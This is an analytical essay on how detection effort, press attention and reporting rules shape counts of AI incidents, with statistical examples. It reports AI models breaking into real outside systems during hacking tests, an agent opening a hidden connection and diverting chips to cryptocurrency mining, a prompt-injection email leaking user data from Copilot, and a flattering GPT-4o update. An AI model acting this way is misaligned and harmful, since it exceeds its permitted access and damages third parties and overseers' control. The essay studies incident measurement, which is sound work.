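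News sites still have much of the influence over these tallies. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the Guardian supplied the most reports to AIID (143), followed by the Verge (95) and the New York Times (94). The eight leading sites all publish mainly in English. In AIAAIC, which records countries, 47% of incidents concerned the United States alone, compared with 6.5% for the United Kingdom and 2.3% for India, which has about four times as many people as the United States. Some of this difference is probably real, because American companies and public bodies adopted AI early. But the Kosovo entries suggest that some of it reflects search effort, since one editor found 15 incidents by searching that small country's press.

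Well-known companies also attract reporters. The most frequent deployers in AIID in 2024 were Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36) and Google (28). Allmendinger and colleagues found that five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents they could match to a listed company's filings, and they caution that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. These companies also have so many users that one would expect them to be involved in many incidents even if reporters paid equal attention to every company. The counts alone therefore can't be used to separate the effect of fame from the effect of heavy use.

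Harms also differ in how easy they are to discover. At least nine of the 148 new entries from May to July 2026 concern court papers in which AI allegedly introduced errors, such as citations of cases that don't exist. Judges and opposing lawyers have good reasons to check citations, and courts publish their decisions, so these errors must be unusually likely to be detected and reported. Atherton placed only five of the 148 entries under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. One of them concerns hiring software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret. An applicant who never learns about the score can't report it. The counts therefore don't show that invented citations are the more common harm.

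### Changes in rules and software

An incident database's count can change when its criteria for inclusion change. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues proposed indexing the AI Incident Database's backlog of issues separately from its incidents. If the database had instead relaxed its criteria for an incident, its count would have jumped without any new harm.

The number of AI incidents in a tally may depend heavily on how "AI incident" is defined. Agarwal and Nene picked out six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and judged that three might not be AI incidents, depending on the definition. One was about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. Another was about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene attribute to the authors' ethics and the journals' screening. Six entries are too few to estimate how many a stricter definition would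 remove from AIAAIC, but the number could be large.

AIID's editors published new guidelines in October 2026. Atherton and McGregor describe the rules as defaults, which editors may set aside if following them strictly would make an entry misleading, hard to understand or unfair to the evidence. That is reasonable for an archive whose main purpose is to preserve individual cases, but it makes counts harder to compare over time, because two editors, or the same editor in two different years, may divide similar events differently. AIID's entries from mid-2026 include a single incident for more than 8,000 users wrongly banned by Discord's automated moderation system, and separate incidents for two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart.

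AIM leaves most such decisions to software, and its website gives a machine-written reason for each classification. The software can class a story as an incident, a hazard, complementary information (news about an earlier incident), a beneficial use of AI or unrelated. In one example from the OECD, it classed a story about the funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because the weapons had not yet harmed anyone. If the OECD replaced the model behind these decisions with a slightly stricter or looser one, many stories could move into or out of the incident category at once.

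AIM's software also has to recognise when several stories describe the same event. Suppose that 100 events receive five stories each, and the software wrongly treats 4% of the stories as separate events. The count is then 120. If newspapers print ten stories about each event instead, the same error rate produces a count of 140, a 17% rise with no change in the number of harmful events. AIID's editors can make this mistake too, but they search for an existing record before they create a new one. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped AIM's records again before counting them, and anyone who uses AIM's raw totals should probably do the same.

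### What companies report about themselves

Journalists, courts and victims supply most of the information in the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how much comes from the companies involved through their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements. The researchers matched AI incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after.

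The companies themselves reported 33 of these 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in SEC filings. This count leaves out blog posts, statements to reporters, and private companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Richards and colleagues looked at public responses of any kind and found that only 5.8% of new incidents have had an official response from a developer or deployer since AIID began recording them in 2023. A response usually follows a story that someone else has already published.

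Companies were more willing to describe general risks than particular incidents. For half of the 1,901 incidents, a company involved had listed the relevant type of risk before the event or did so in its next filing. The share was 67% for system failures, such as false output or a security hole, but only 2% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that this is because a failing product costs the company money, while harm spread over the public seldom gives anyone grounds to sue.

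Companies also quickly began disclosing more types of AI risk in their filings. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of many types of risk rose at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests a common cause rather than separate discoveries about each risk. A count of AI risks based on company filings would have risen sharply, and much of the rise would have come from companies' greater willingness to mention AI.

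### Break-ins during security tests

For some incidents, the developer holds most of the evidence. In the summer of 2026, models from several AI companies entered real outside systems while the companies were testing the models' ability to attack computers. The public learned of these cases in different ways.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published an account in August. Anthropic disclosed four cases involving its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September, and discussed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). UK government testers reported a further case. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.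 Meta and Google confirmed that such intrusions had happened.

A developer can disclose only the incidents that it or somebody else has noticed, so a ranking based on these disclosures, which would put Anthropic at the bottom, would partly reflect how hard each developer had looked. A company whose staff read through the records of old tests may find several break-ins, while one that never looks will report none, even if its models behaved worse. The ranking would also depend on how incidents are counted, since Google's intrusions into three companies could count as one incident or three.

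Outsiders seldom have the evidence to identify or explain an AI incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public incident databases usually lack the material needed to explain what an agent did, such as its activity logs and written reasoning. Developers and deployers hold that material. A company whose systems are broken into may notice the intrusion, but it would often struggle to tell an AI model under test from a human attacker.

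The timing of entries adds a smaller distortion. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 closed before AIID had processed several late-July developments involving AI agents, probably including some of these. AIID's count for that quarter therefore misses part of what may have been the quarter's most important news.

### What the law requires companies to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make counts depend less on press coverage and on companies' willingness to disclose them. But the main laws cover only a small part of what the public databases collect, and the required reports don't go to those databases.

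Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems to market surveillance authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the Act does not require companies to inform the public. A company could therefore comply fully without AIID's count changing.

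California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
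- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury

The fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, counts even if it causes no harm, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

These conditions would probably have excluded most of the break-ins of 2026. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. If so, a count of legally reportable incidents would have included none of the several that were disclosed voluntarily. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

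The same events could produce no incident reports under one version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and several under another, because the versions set different reporting thresholds. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition instead. An accident that injured 50 people and caused little other damage would not have met the earlier threshold, but under the final version a single injury can be enough if it results from a loss of control of the model.

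None of these laws can explain the growth from 149 incidents to 362. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. The EU AI Act's first prohibitions and its obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, but Article 73 did not. New York's lawmakers did not settle the final text of the RAISE Act until 2026.

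Williams and Scurrell argue that the published totals are severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and partly because the legal thresholds for reporting are so high. The first reason is convincing, but the second has little to do with AIID, whose editors accept any credible published account whether or not the law required anyone to report the event. High thresholds mainly limit the official counts that regulators may one day publish. The case of the grandmother who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam could appear in AIID as soon as a newspaper covered it, but it would almost certainly fall outside all three laws.

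## Where does the comparison between vulnerabilities and AI incidents fail?

The count formula fits vulnerabilities and AI incidents equally well, but a vulnerability is a lasting flaw and an incident is an event. This and several other differences change how detection effort distorts the count, sometimes making the distortion worse and sometimes reducing it.

### Flaws run out, harmful events recur

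When developers fix vulnerabilities, fewer remain to be found, so a surge in vulnerability reports should eventually be followed by a decline. But AI incidents continue as long as people use a system that sometimes fails.

More detection effort raises a vulnerability count temporarily, because the old flaws run out, but it raises an incident count for as long as the effort lasts. Suppose people hold a million conversations a month with a chatbot, and one in 10,000 does harm. If 5% of those 100 harmful events reach a database, the monthly count is 5. If journalists become more interested and 20% reach it, the count rises to 20 and stays there until they lose interest. Since an incident count stays proportional to the detection probability, waiting doesn't remove the detection bias, which in this respect is stronger for incidents than for vulnerabilities.

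Recurrence also makes a lasting fall in an incident count easier to interpret. If use, attention and reporting stay the same, such a fall means that the system is doing less harm, whereas a vulnerability count can fall simply because searchers have already found the easy flaws.

A chatbot can become safer per conversation and still do more harm overall if people use it more, whereas a browser doesn't acquire more flaws when more people install it. In practice, use rarely stays the same. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% in 2024 to about a third in 2025. But the number of conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12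 million, so the number that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. These totals are probably too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on conversations it described as challenging. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

Past events are an exception, because there is a fixed number of them to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. It found three, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. It then found a fourth in a set of runs that the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. A company that searches its archive for the first time may therefore report a burst of incidents that later searches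 won't repeat.

### Finding a weakness before it does harm

A safer product can have a higher CVE count mainly because researchers can find and report a vulnerability before any attacker uses it.

Unlike a vulnerability, an AI incident usually can't be recorded until someone has been harmed. If testers find a weakness in a chatbot and the developer fixes it, the chatbot causes fewer incidents and its count falls, as it should. Searching raises the count only when it looks for harm itself, for example by reading complaints or monitoring conversations. Detection bias is therefore weaker for practices that find weaknesses but remains strong for those that find harm.

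AIID also contains some test results, so the separation is not complete. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. Three of those entries reported safety tests in which testers got harmful responses from a chatbot. Testing more chatbots can therefore raise AIID's count even if nobody has been hurt.

Testing AI models can also cause incidents, while code review has no comparable side effect. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability that the company regularly runs before releasing a model. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. A developer that never ran such tests could not have had these incidents. The extra testing raised the true number of harmful events, so this isn't detection bias, but it can also give a more careful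 developer a higher count.

### Obvious harms and hidden ones

A fatal car crash leaves a wreck and a police report, so nearly every one is detected. If people detect 90% of one manufacturer's fatal crashes and 99% of another's, the difference can distort a comparison by only 10%. A person rejected by a biased hiring algorithm, however, sees only an ordinary rejection. If one in 1,000 unfair rejections is detected at one company and one in 100 at another, perhaps because auditors have examined the second company's system, the second company will have ten times as many recorded incidents even if both unfairly reject the same number of people. Detection bias can therefore be far larger for hidden harms than for obvious ones. AIID's total combines both kinds of harm, so an analyst can't correct it with a single adjustment for detection bias.

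Victims can't notice some AI harms. Paeth and colleagues discuss an AIID entry about YouTube, which reportedly recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election result. No user could have discovered this alone, because it requires comparing many people's recommendations. The number of recorded incidents of this kind therefore depends almost entirely on how many such studies researchers do. The same is true of gradual harms, such as dependence on a chatbot.

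People may notice a harm without knowing that AI played a part in it. Hugging Face noticed the break-in of July 2026 and announced it on 16 July. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models five days later. Without that statement, the break-in might have remained on record as an ordinary cyberattack. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

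The same problem affects deaths. Relatives of someone who has died may learn that a chatbot was involved only if they find the conversations. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues found only three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm linked to chatbots in AIM's US records for 2025. Nobody knows how many others there were. Detection bias is weakest when both the harm and the AI system are obvious, as in a driverless car crash.

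### Attributing an incident to a company

A CVE entry normally identifies the product and the affected versions, but an AI incident can involve the company that built a system, another that deployed it, and someone who misused it.

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and bypassing identity checks, and took over Instagram accounts, including those of Sephora and the Obama White House. AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the assistant. Allmendinger and colleagues named only Meta, as both provider and deployer, because the hackers had exploited Meta's system rather than put it into service.

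This choice affects Meta's score, because Allmendinger and colleagues divide each incident equally among its deployers when they compare companies. They treat Meta as the only deployer, so they assign it the whole incident. Under AIID's labels, Meta and the hackers would each be assigned half.

The Instagram case is relatively simple because Meta both built and deployed the assistant. One organization did both in almost 45% of the 962 AIID incidents that Richards and colleagues examined. When two companies are involved, each can blame the other. After a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could tailor it to their own practice. In another 9.4% of the incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and most of these involved deepfakes. This information was missing more often in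 Allmendinger and colleagues' data, where 1,706 of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use had no named provider or deployer.

A company's incident count also depends on the chance that an entry names the company. This chance is probably higher for the maker of a famous chatbot than for the maker of an obscure image generator whose output nobody can trace. Uneven attribution increases the bias in comparisons between companies, but it doesn't affect the total for AI as a whole.

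The system may also have changed since the incident. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, for reasons that were not obvious even to OpenAI. The following month, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can change a system without notifying its deployers. If an entry names only "Grok", readers can't tell whether the version involved is still in use. Missing version information makes comparisons before and after a repair unreliable even if people detect every incident, so it is a different kind of error from detection bias.

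### Failures that happen only sometimes

An engineer who receives a report of a software flaw can usually run the same input and see the same failure. This confirms that the flaw exists and helps the engineer recognise duplicate reports. Some software flaws appear only intermittently, but intermittent failures are normal in language models, because a model can respond differently each time to the same input.

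In one of the break-ins, an experimental Claude model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the record, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack. The mild outcome may therefore have been partly luck, but an incident database records only what happened that one time.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of its most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A tester who runs one of the newer models once will probably see nothing wrong, and one who runs it five times still has about a one in six chance of missing the problem. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs nearly 7,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing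 it. Detection bias is therefore stronger for AI incidents than for software vulnerabilities, because testers have to think of the right test and then repeat it many times.

A count of flaws also can't show an improvement from 80% to 30%, because the weakness exists both before and after. But the number of incidents would fall if people used the newer models as often and in the same circumstances.

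Incidents are also difficult to count because sources group repeated events and reports differently. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in seven test runs, which the company counts as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same target. The OECD's AIM has at least two entries about these events: *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated 30 July, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September. The AI Incident Database groups both of Anthropic's posts and several press stories into one entry.

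A single entry can also stand for thousands of events. The AIID entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched to their question rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The two entries from 2024 described one suicide each, while the 12 from 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events, nearly all of them in two entries that summarised a widespread problem. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of events they described rose at least five-thousandfold, but the researchers' own estimate of harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7. Differences this large can easily outweigh any effect of detection effort.

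### What if journalists do most of the searching?

The strongest argument against applying the software lesson to AI incidents is that a company's own searching affects its incident count much less than its vulnerability count. Developers and security researchers find many of the vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue, so a company that searches harder can raise its own count, as Mozilla did. Most AI incidents reach the databases through the press, and companies report fewer than 2% of them in their financial filings. Suppose a company has 50 entries in AIID and only one came from its own disclosures. If it monitors its systems more closely and discloses twice as much, its count will rise to 51. If this argument is right, a high incident count is better evidence of harm than a high CVE count.

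This argument is largely right for harms that outsiders can see. Police officers, courts and victims learn about car crashes and deepfake scams whether or not the manufacturer or social network is looking for them. The argument is much less convincing for harms that only the developer can see.

The share of incidents that companies report in their filings understates how much their searching can affect the databases. The break-ins by Anthropic's models are an example. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it found the first three incidents within a day. News coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) appeared the day Anthropic published the incidents, and they later entered AIM and AIID. Someone who classified the sources of these entries might well attribute them to the press, but journalists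 had a story only because Anthropic had searched its own records.

One entry more or less hardly changes the total of 148 entries that Atherton listed for May to July 2026, but it could easily change a ranking of developers by the number of times their models have broken into outside systems.

The same can happen when a company publishes statistics. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An OpenAI statement about such users became the basis of one of the two AIID entries that summarised a widespread problem. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. Gemini's users presumably have such conversations too.

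Journalists' attention is also a form of detection effort. If journalists do most of the searching, a high incident count is less likely to mean that a developer is careful and more likely to mean that it is famous. Detection bias therefore remains for most incidents, but it has a different source. Fame is a confounder, like the popularity of a software package, and analysts can try to adjust for it. Incidents that only the developer can see are much more like software vulnerabilities, because a high count may reflect the developer's careful searching. Such incidents may become more common as companies run more AI agents on their own computers.

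### Closer pairings

Many of these difficulties arise from comparing a count of flaws with a count of events. A more natural comparison would pair vulnerabilities with reports of flaws in AI systems, and exploited vulnerabilities with AI incidents. Reports of AI flaws come from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

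| | Vulnerability | AI flaw report | Exploited vulnerability | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry describes | A flaw | A weakness in a model or the software around it | A flaw that attackers have used | A harmful event or near miss |
| Who tends to find it | Developers and researchers | Developers and researchers | Victims and security firms | Victims and journalists |
| Does a repetition add an entry? | No | There is no agreed rule | No | Often |

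AI flaw reports are closely comparable to vulnerability reports. Ezell and colleagues cite red-teamers who used malicious instructions in an email to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal sensitive information about a user. Researchers could find this weakness, and Microsoft could repair it, before a criminal used it. A company that hires more red-teamers will find more such weaknesses, so detection bias should affect these reports about as much as it affects CVEs.

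Anthropic's experience supports this. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had published milder examples of the same reckless behaviour in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A rival that had published nothing would have had fewer known flaws. Anthropic also admits that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave conflicting signs of whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted systems, so the lack of findings about that situation was not evidence that its models were safe in it.

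The comparison is imperfect because a model's weakness may appear in only some runs, and a repair may make it rarer without eliminating it. AI also has no established counterpart to the CVE Program's counting rules. Paeth and colleagues mention an AI Vulnerability Database modelled partly on CVE, but companies are not required to send it their red-team findings. Counts of AI flaw reports are therefore even less suitable than CVE counts for ranking developers.

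Counts of exploited vulnerabilities, like counts of incidents, depend on detection, and Google's and VulnCheck's lists of exploited vulnerabilities grew at very different rates in 2026. But an exploited vulnerability gets one entry whether attackers use it against one victim or 10,000, so such a list can't show whether the harm from a known weakness is growing. The weakness in Meta's assistant would appear once, however many Instagram accounts the hackers stole.

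Most AI incidents also involve no attack on a flaw. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, but in a typical deepfake scam the AI tool works as designed. When a chatbot invents a court case, there is usually no attacker. An incident in which somebody does attack an AI system is more like a security breach than a vulnerability. A breach is one successful attack on one victim, and breach counts, like incident counts, rise with use and detection effort.

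## Can incident counts show whether a developer's safety practices work?

Zahan scored software packages on their security practices and compared the scores with counts of vulnerabilities. Researchers could do the same for AI developers by scoring their safety practices and checking whether developers with higher scores have fewer incidents.

### The study one would like to run

Two recent indexes could supply the score. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts gave letter grades, which the institute converted to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and averaged. Anthropic scored highest (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), and the French company Mistral scored lowest (0.33).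 In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and how people use them. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The outcome could be the number of AIID incidents that name each company as developer in the year after the grading. A suitable model would be

log expected incidents = a + b × score + log usage

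With the usage term, the model compares incidents per user. If b were −0.36, each extra grade point would be associated with 30% fewer incidents per user (exp(−0.36) = 0.70).

Nobody appears to have published such a regression. Without the usage term, better grades would probably go with more incidents, because the four companies with the best grades in the AI Safety Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) all appear often in the incident databases. In the data of Allmendinger and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic were both among the private companies with the most incidents. The Transparency Index might well give the opposite result, because its three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to businesses, so the public seldom encounters their models. The Scorecard studies also differed on the sign of the relationship.

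Both scores partly depend on incidents. The 2026 Safety Index has a new indicator for major safety incidents and the company's response to them, so an incident can lower a company's score directly. Another of its indicators rewards reporting serious incidents to governments, and the Transparency Index gives points for disclosing security and misuse incidents. The first indicator links high scores to low incident counts, while the other two link them to high counts. Because the experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, a researcher can't remove a single indicator from the published grade, and would have to drop the two affected domains of the Safety Index and average the other four.

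The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive developer would therefore get a low grade. Secrecy also keeps incidents out of the databases, so the regression could make this developer's supposedly poor practices look effective.

### The nearest published work

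Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied vulnerability disclosure policies, which explain how outsiders can report flaws to a company and whether it will pay for reports. They examined 264 AI vendors from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of 1,130 AIID incidents up to the end of 2024, they linked 320 to 47 of the vendors.

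One study examined whether AI vendors' policies for accepting reports cover the kinds of harm that actually occur. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. OpenAI appeared in more of the misinformation incidents than any other company, and its policy excludes such problems because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

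Policies also tended to follow incidents. AIID includes incidents involving these vendors from as early as 2012, but the first policy to mention AI dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Piao and colleagues point out that vendors may have accepted reports of AI flaws under general rules before then, or dealt with the flaws internally.

The study did not test whether vendors with better policies have fewer incidents, and a simple comparison would be misleading. Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the nine vendors that most actively encourage reports of AI flaws, but they are also among the companies with the most incidents. No incident is linked to 217 of the 264 vendors, presumably including most of the 96 that have no reporting channel. Many of these vendors are young companies that journalists rarely write about, so their lack of linked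 incidents is not evidence that having no channel prevents harm.

A better test would compare two kinds of incident at the same vendor before and after it began a bug bounty. If the bounty accepts reports of data leaks but not of false answers, it should reduce leaks and leave false answers about as common as before. Changes in the vendor's fame or number of users would cancel out if they affected both kinds equally. These data include too few incidents for this test, since 320 incidents among 47 vendors is about seven each, spread over more than a decade.

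### Few developers, with unequal use and fame

With only nine companies, a correlation between score and incidents would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The sample is also too small to adjust for many differences between companies. Zahan adjusted for six characteristics using 145,817 packages. Doing the same with nine companies would require estimating eight coefficients from nine data points, and such a model can fit almost any data well.

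Earlier editions of the indexes add only limited evidence. The Safety Index has appeared four times with mostly the same indicators, but Anthropic's grades in successive editions are far from independent. The Transparency Index kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged in 2025. Its average score fell from 58 to about 41, and some of that fall must come from the stricter indicators.

Companies also differ greatly in how many people use their products. Suppose one developer has 30 incidents and 600 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 50 million users. The first has three times as many incidents, but the second has four times as many per user. To include usage in the regression, a researcher needs figures that most developers don't publish. Wan and colleagues found that usage is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

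To adjust for fame, an analyst could count news articles about each company published before the incidents. Incidents generate coverage, so including later articles could remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Even a good measure of fame might not help much here, because a regression on nine companies can hardly separate the effects of grades, user numbers and press attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are high on all three, while Z.ai and Mistral are lower.

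### Practices that create incident reports

Even if there were hundreds of developers, all equally famous and equally used, some safety practices would raise a developer's incident count by uncovering incidents. The Safety Index's list of major incidents includes two examples. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that attackers, whom it described as sponsored by the Chinese state, were using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations. It banned their accounts and published a report. At Alibaba, a firewall caught an AI agent that had, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency, and the researchers described this in a paper. Each incident is on the list only because the company monitored its systems and was willing to publish what it found.

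A count of the list's entries would also be a poor grade. Anthropic has two entries and xAI has one, but xAI's covers roughly three million sexualised images that its chatbot Grok produced in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. Mistral's only entry is about hackers who stole its source code, not about harm done by its models. The expert panel evidently did not grade by counting entries, since it gave Anthropic a B− for current harms and both xAI and Mistral an F.

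### Practices adopted after incidents

Incidents also lead companies to adopt safety practices (reverse causation), whereas a regression assumes that the practices affect the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues give several examples. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. In 2026 an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI afterwards promised to strengthen its procedures for alerting the police.

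Reverse causation can make a useless practice look harmful or effective, depending on the comparison. Suppose many developers each average ten incidents a year, with random variation. About one in seven will have 14 or more in a given year by chance, and those developers then adopt a new practice that does nothing.

| | Year before adoption | Year after | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that adopt the practice | 15.4 | 10 | 25.4 |
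| Developers that don't | 9.2 | 10 | 19.2 |

An analyst who compares adopters' incident counts before and after adoption will see a 35% fall and may credit the practice, although the earlier count was high only by chance. If the analyst adds up both years instead, developers with the practice will have a third more incidents than those without it, and the analyst may conclude that the practice does harm.

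Counting only incidents that happened after adoption gives the right answer in this example, since both groups average ten. For the Safety Index, this would mean counting incidents after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. But in reality, a developer may have had many incidents last year because its products are riskier, in which case it will tend to have more next year too. The later count would still make the practice look worse than it is.

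### How much of a difference is chance?

Suppose two developers have the same number of users, and one has 20 incidents while the other has 30, a ratio of 1.5. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/20 + 1/30), or 0.29, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio from about 0.85 to 2.6. The developer with 30 incidents could therefore have an underlying rate 15% lower than the other's, or more than twice as high.

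| Incidents at the two developers | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 1.5 | 0.85 to 2.6 |
| 40 and 60 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| 80 and 120 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| 200 and 300 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

If one developer's true incident rate is 1.5 times another's, researchers need about 120 incidents from the first and 80 from the second to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few developers have that many incidents in a year, let alone that many of one kind. Rare events, such as break-ins during security tests, produce too few incidents for a useful comparison. If one developer has four and another has one, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their rates runs from 0.4 to nearly 200.

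Real incident reports also cluster, because a lawsuit over one chatbot death can encourage other families to come forward, and a journalist who has found one failure may look for more. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the interval for 20 and 30 incidents widens to 0.67 to 3.3. These intervals account only for chance, not for detection bias.

### Putting bounds on the bias

An analyst can consider a plausible range for detection bias without measuring it exactly. If there are no false reports, VanderWeele and Li's formula gives the true ratio as the observed ratio divided by the relative detection, which here is the chance that an incident comes to light at the developer with the practice divided by the chance at the developer without it.

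Suppose the developer with the practice has 0.7 times as many recorded incidents per user as its rival. If its relative detection could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the true ratio could be anything from 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35 to 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. The developer might have 65% fewer harmful events per user than its rival or 40% more. It has fewer only if its harmful events are more than 70% as likely to come to light as its rival's.

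Chance widens the range further. If the ratio of 0.7 came from 21 incidents against 30, its 95% confidence interval would be 0.40 to 1.2. Allowing for detection bias as well would widen the interval to between 0.2 and 2.4, so the practice could greatly reduce incidents, have no effect or increase them.

The calculation is more useful for harms that are hard to miss. For fatal car crashes, relative detection might lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so an observed ratio of 0.7 would mean a true ratio between 0.64 and 0.78. If usage were known and there were enough crashes to rule out chance, that would be good evidence that one manufacturer's cars are safer. Showing that a particular practice was the reason would take more evidence. For any harm, analysts should choose the range for relative detection before they see the counts, so that they can't pick one that gives the answer they want.

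### When is the direction of the bias known?

An analyst may know the direction of detection bias but not its size. If a practice, such as monitoring conversations and publishing the incidents found, can only raise the chance that an incident becomes known, relative detection is at least 1. When the developer with the practice has 0.7 times as many reported incidents as one without it, the true ratio is 0.7 or less, so the count may understate the benefit. When it has 1.5 times as many, the true ratio could be anything up to 1.5, so the higher count is almost no evidence about whether the practice works. This reasoning covers only detection bias, and differences in use, fame or luck could still explain either result.

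Treating a drop in a developer's incident count as evidence that a safety practice works assumes that the practice doesn't hide incidents. An incident is counted only if the developer finds it and decides to publish it, and a practice can make the developer more likely to find incidents but less likely to publish them. Suppose a company used to find 30% of its incidents and publish 90% of those. It then sets up a monitoring team that finds 60%, but its lawyers now review each case and allow only one in three to be published. The share of incidents that become public falls from 27% to 20%, so the company's count drops by about a quarter, although it causes as much harm as before.

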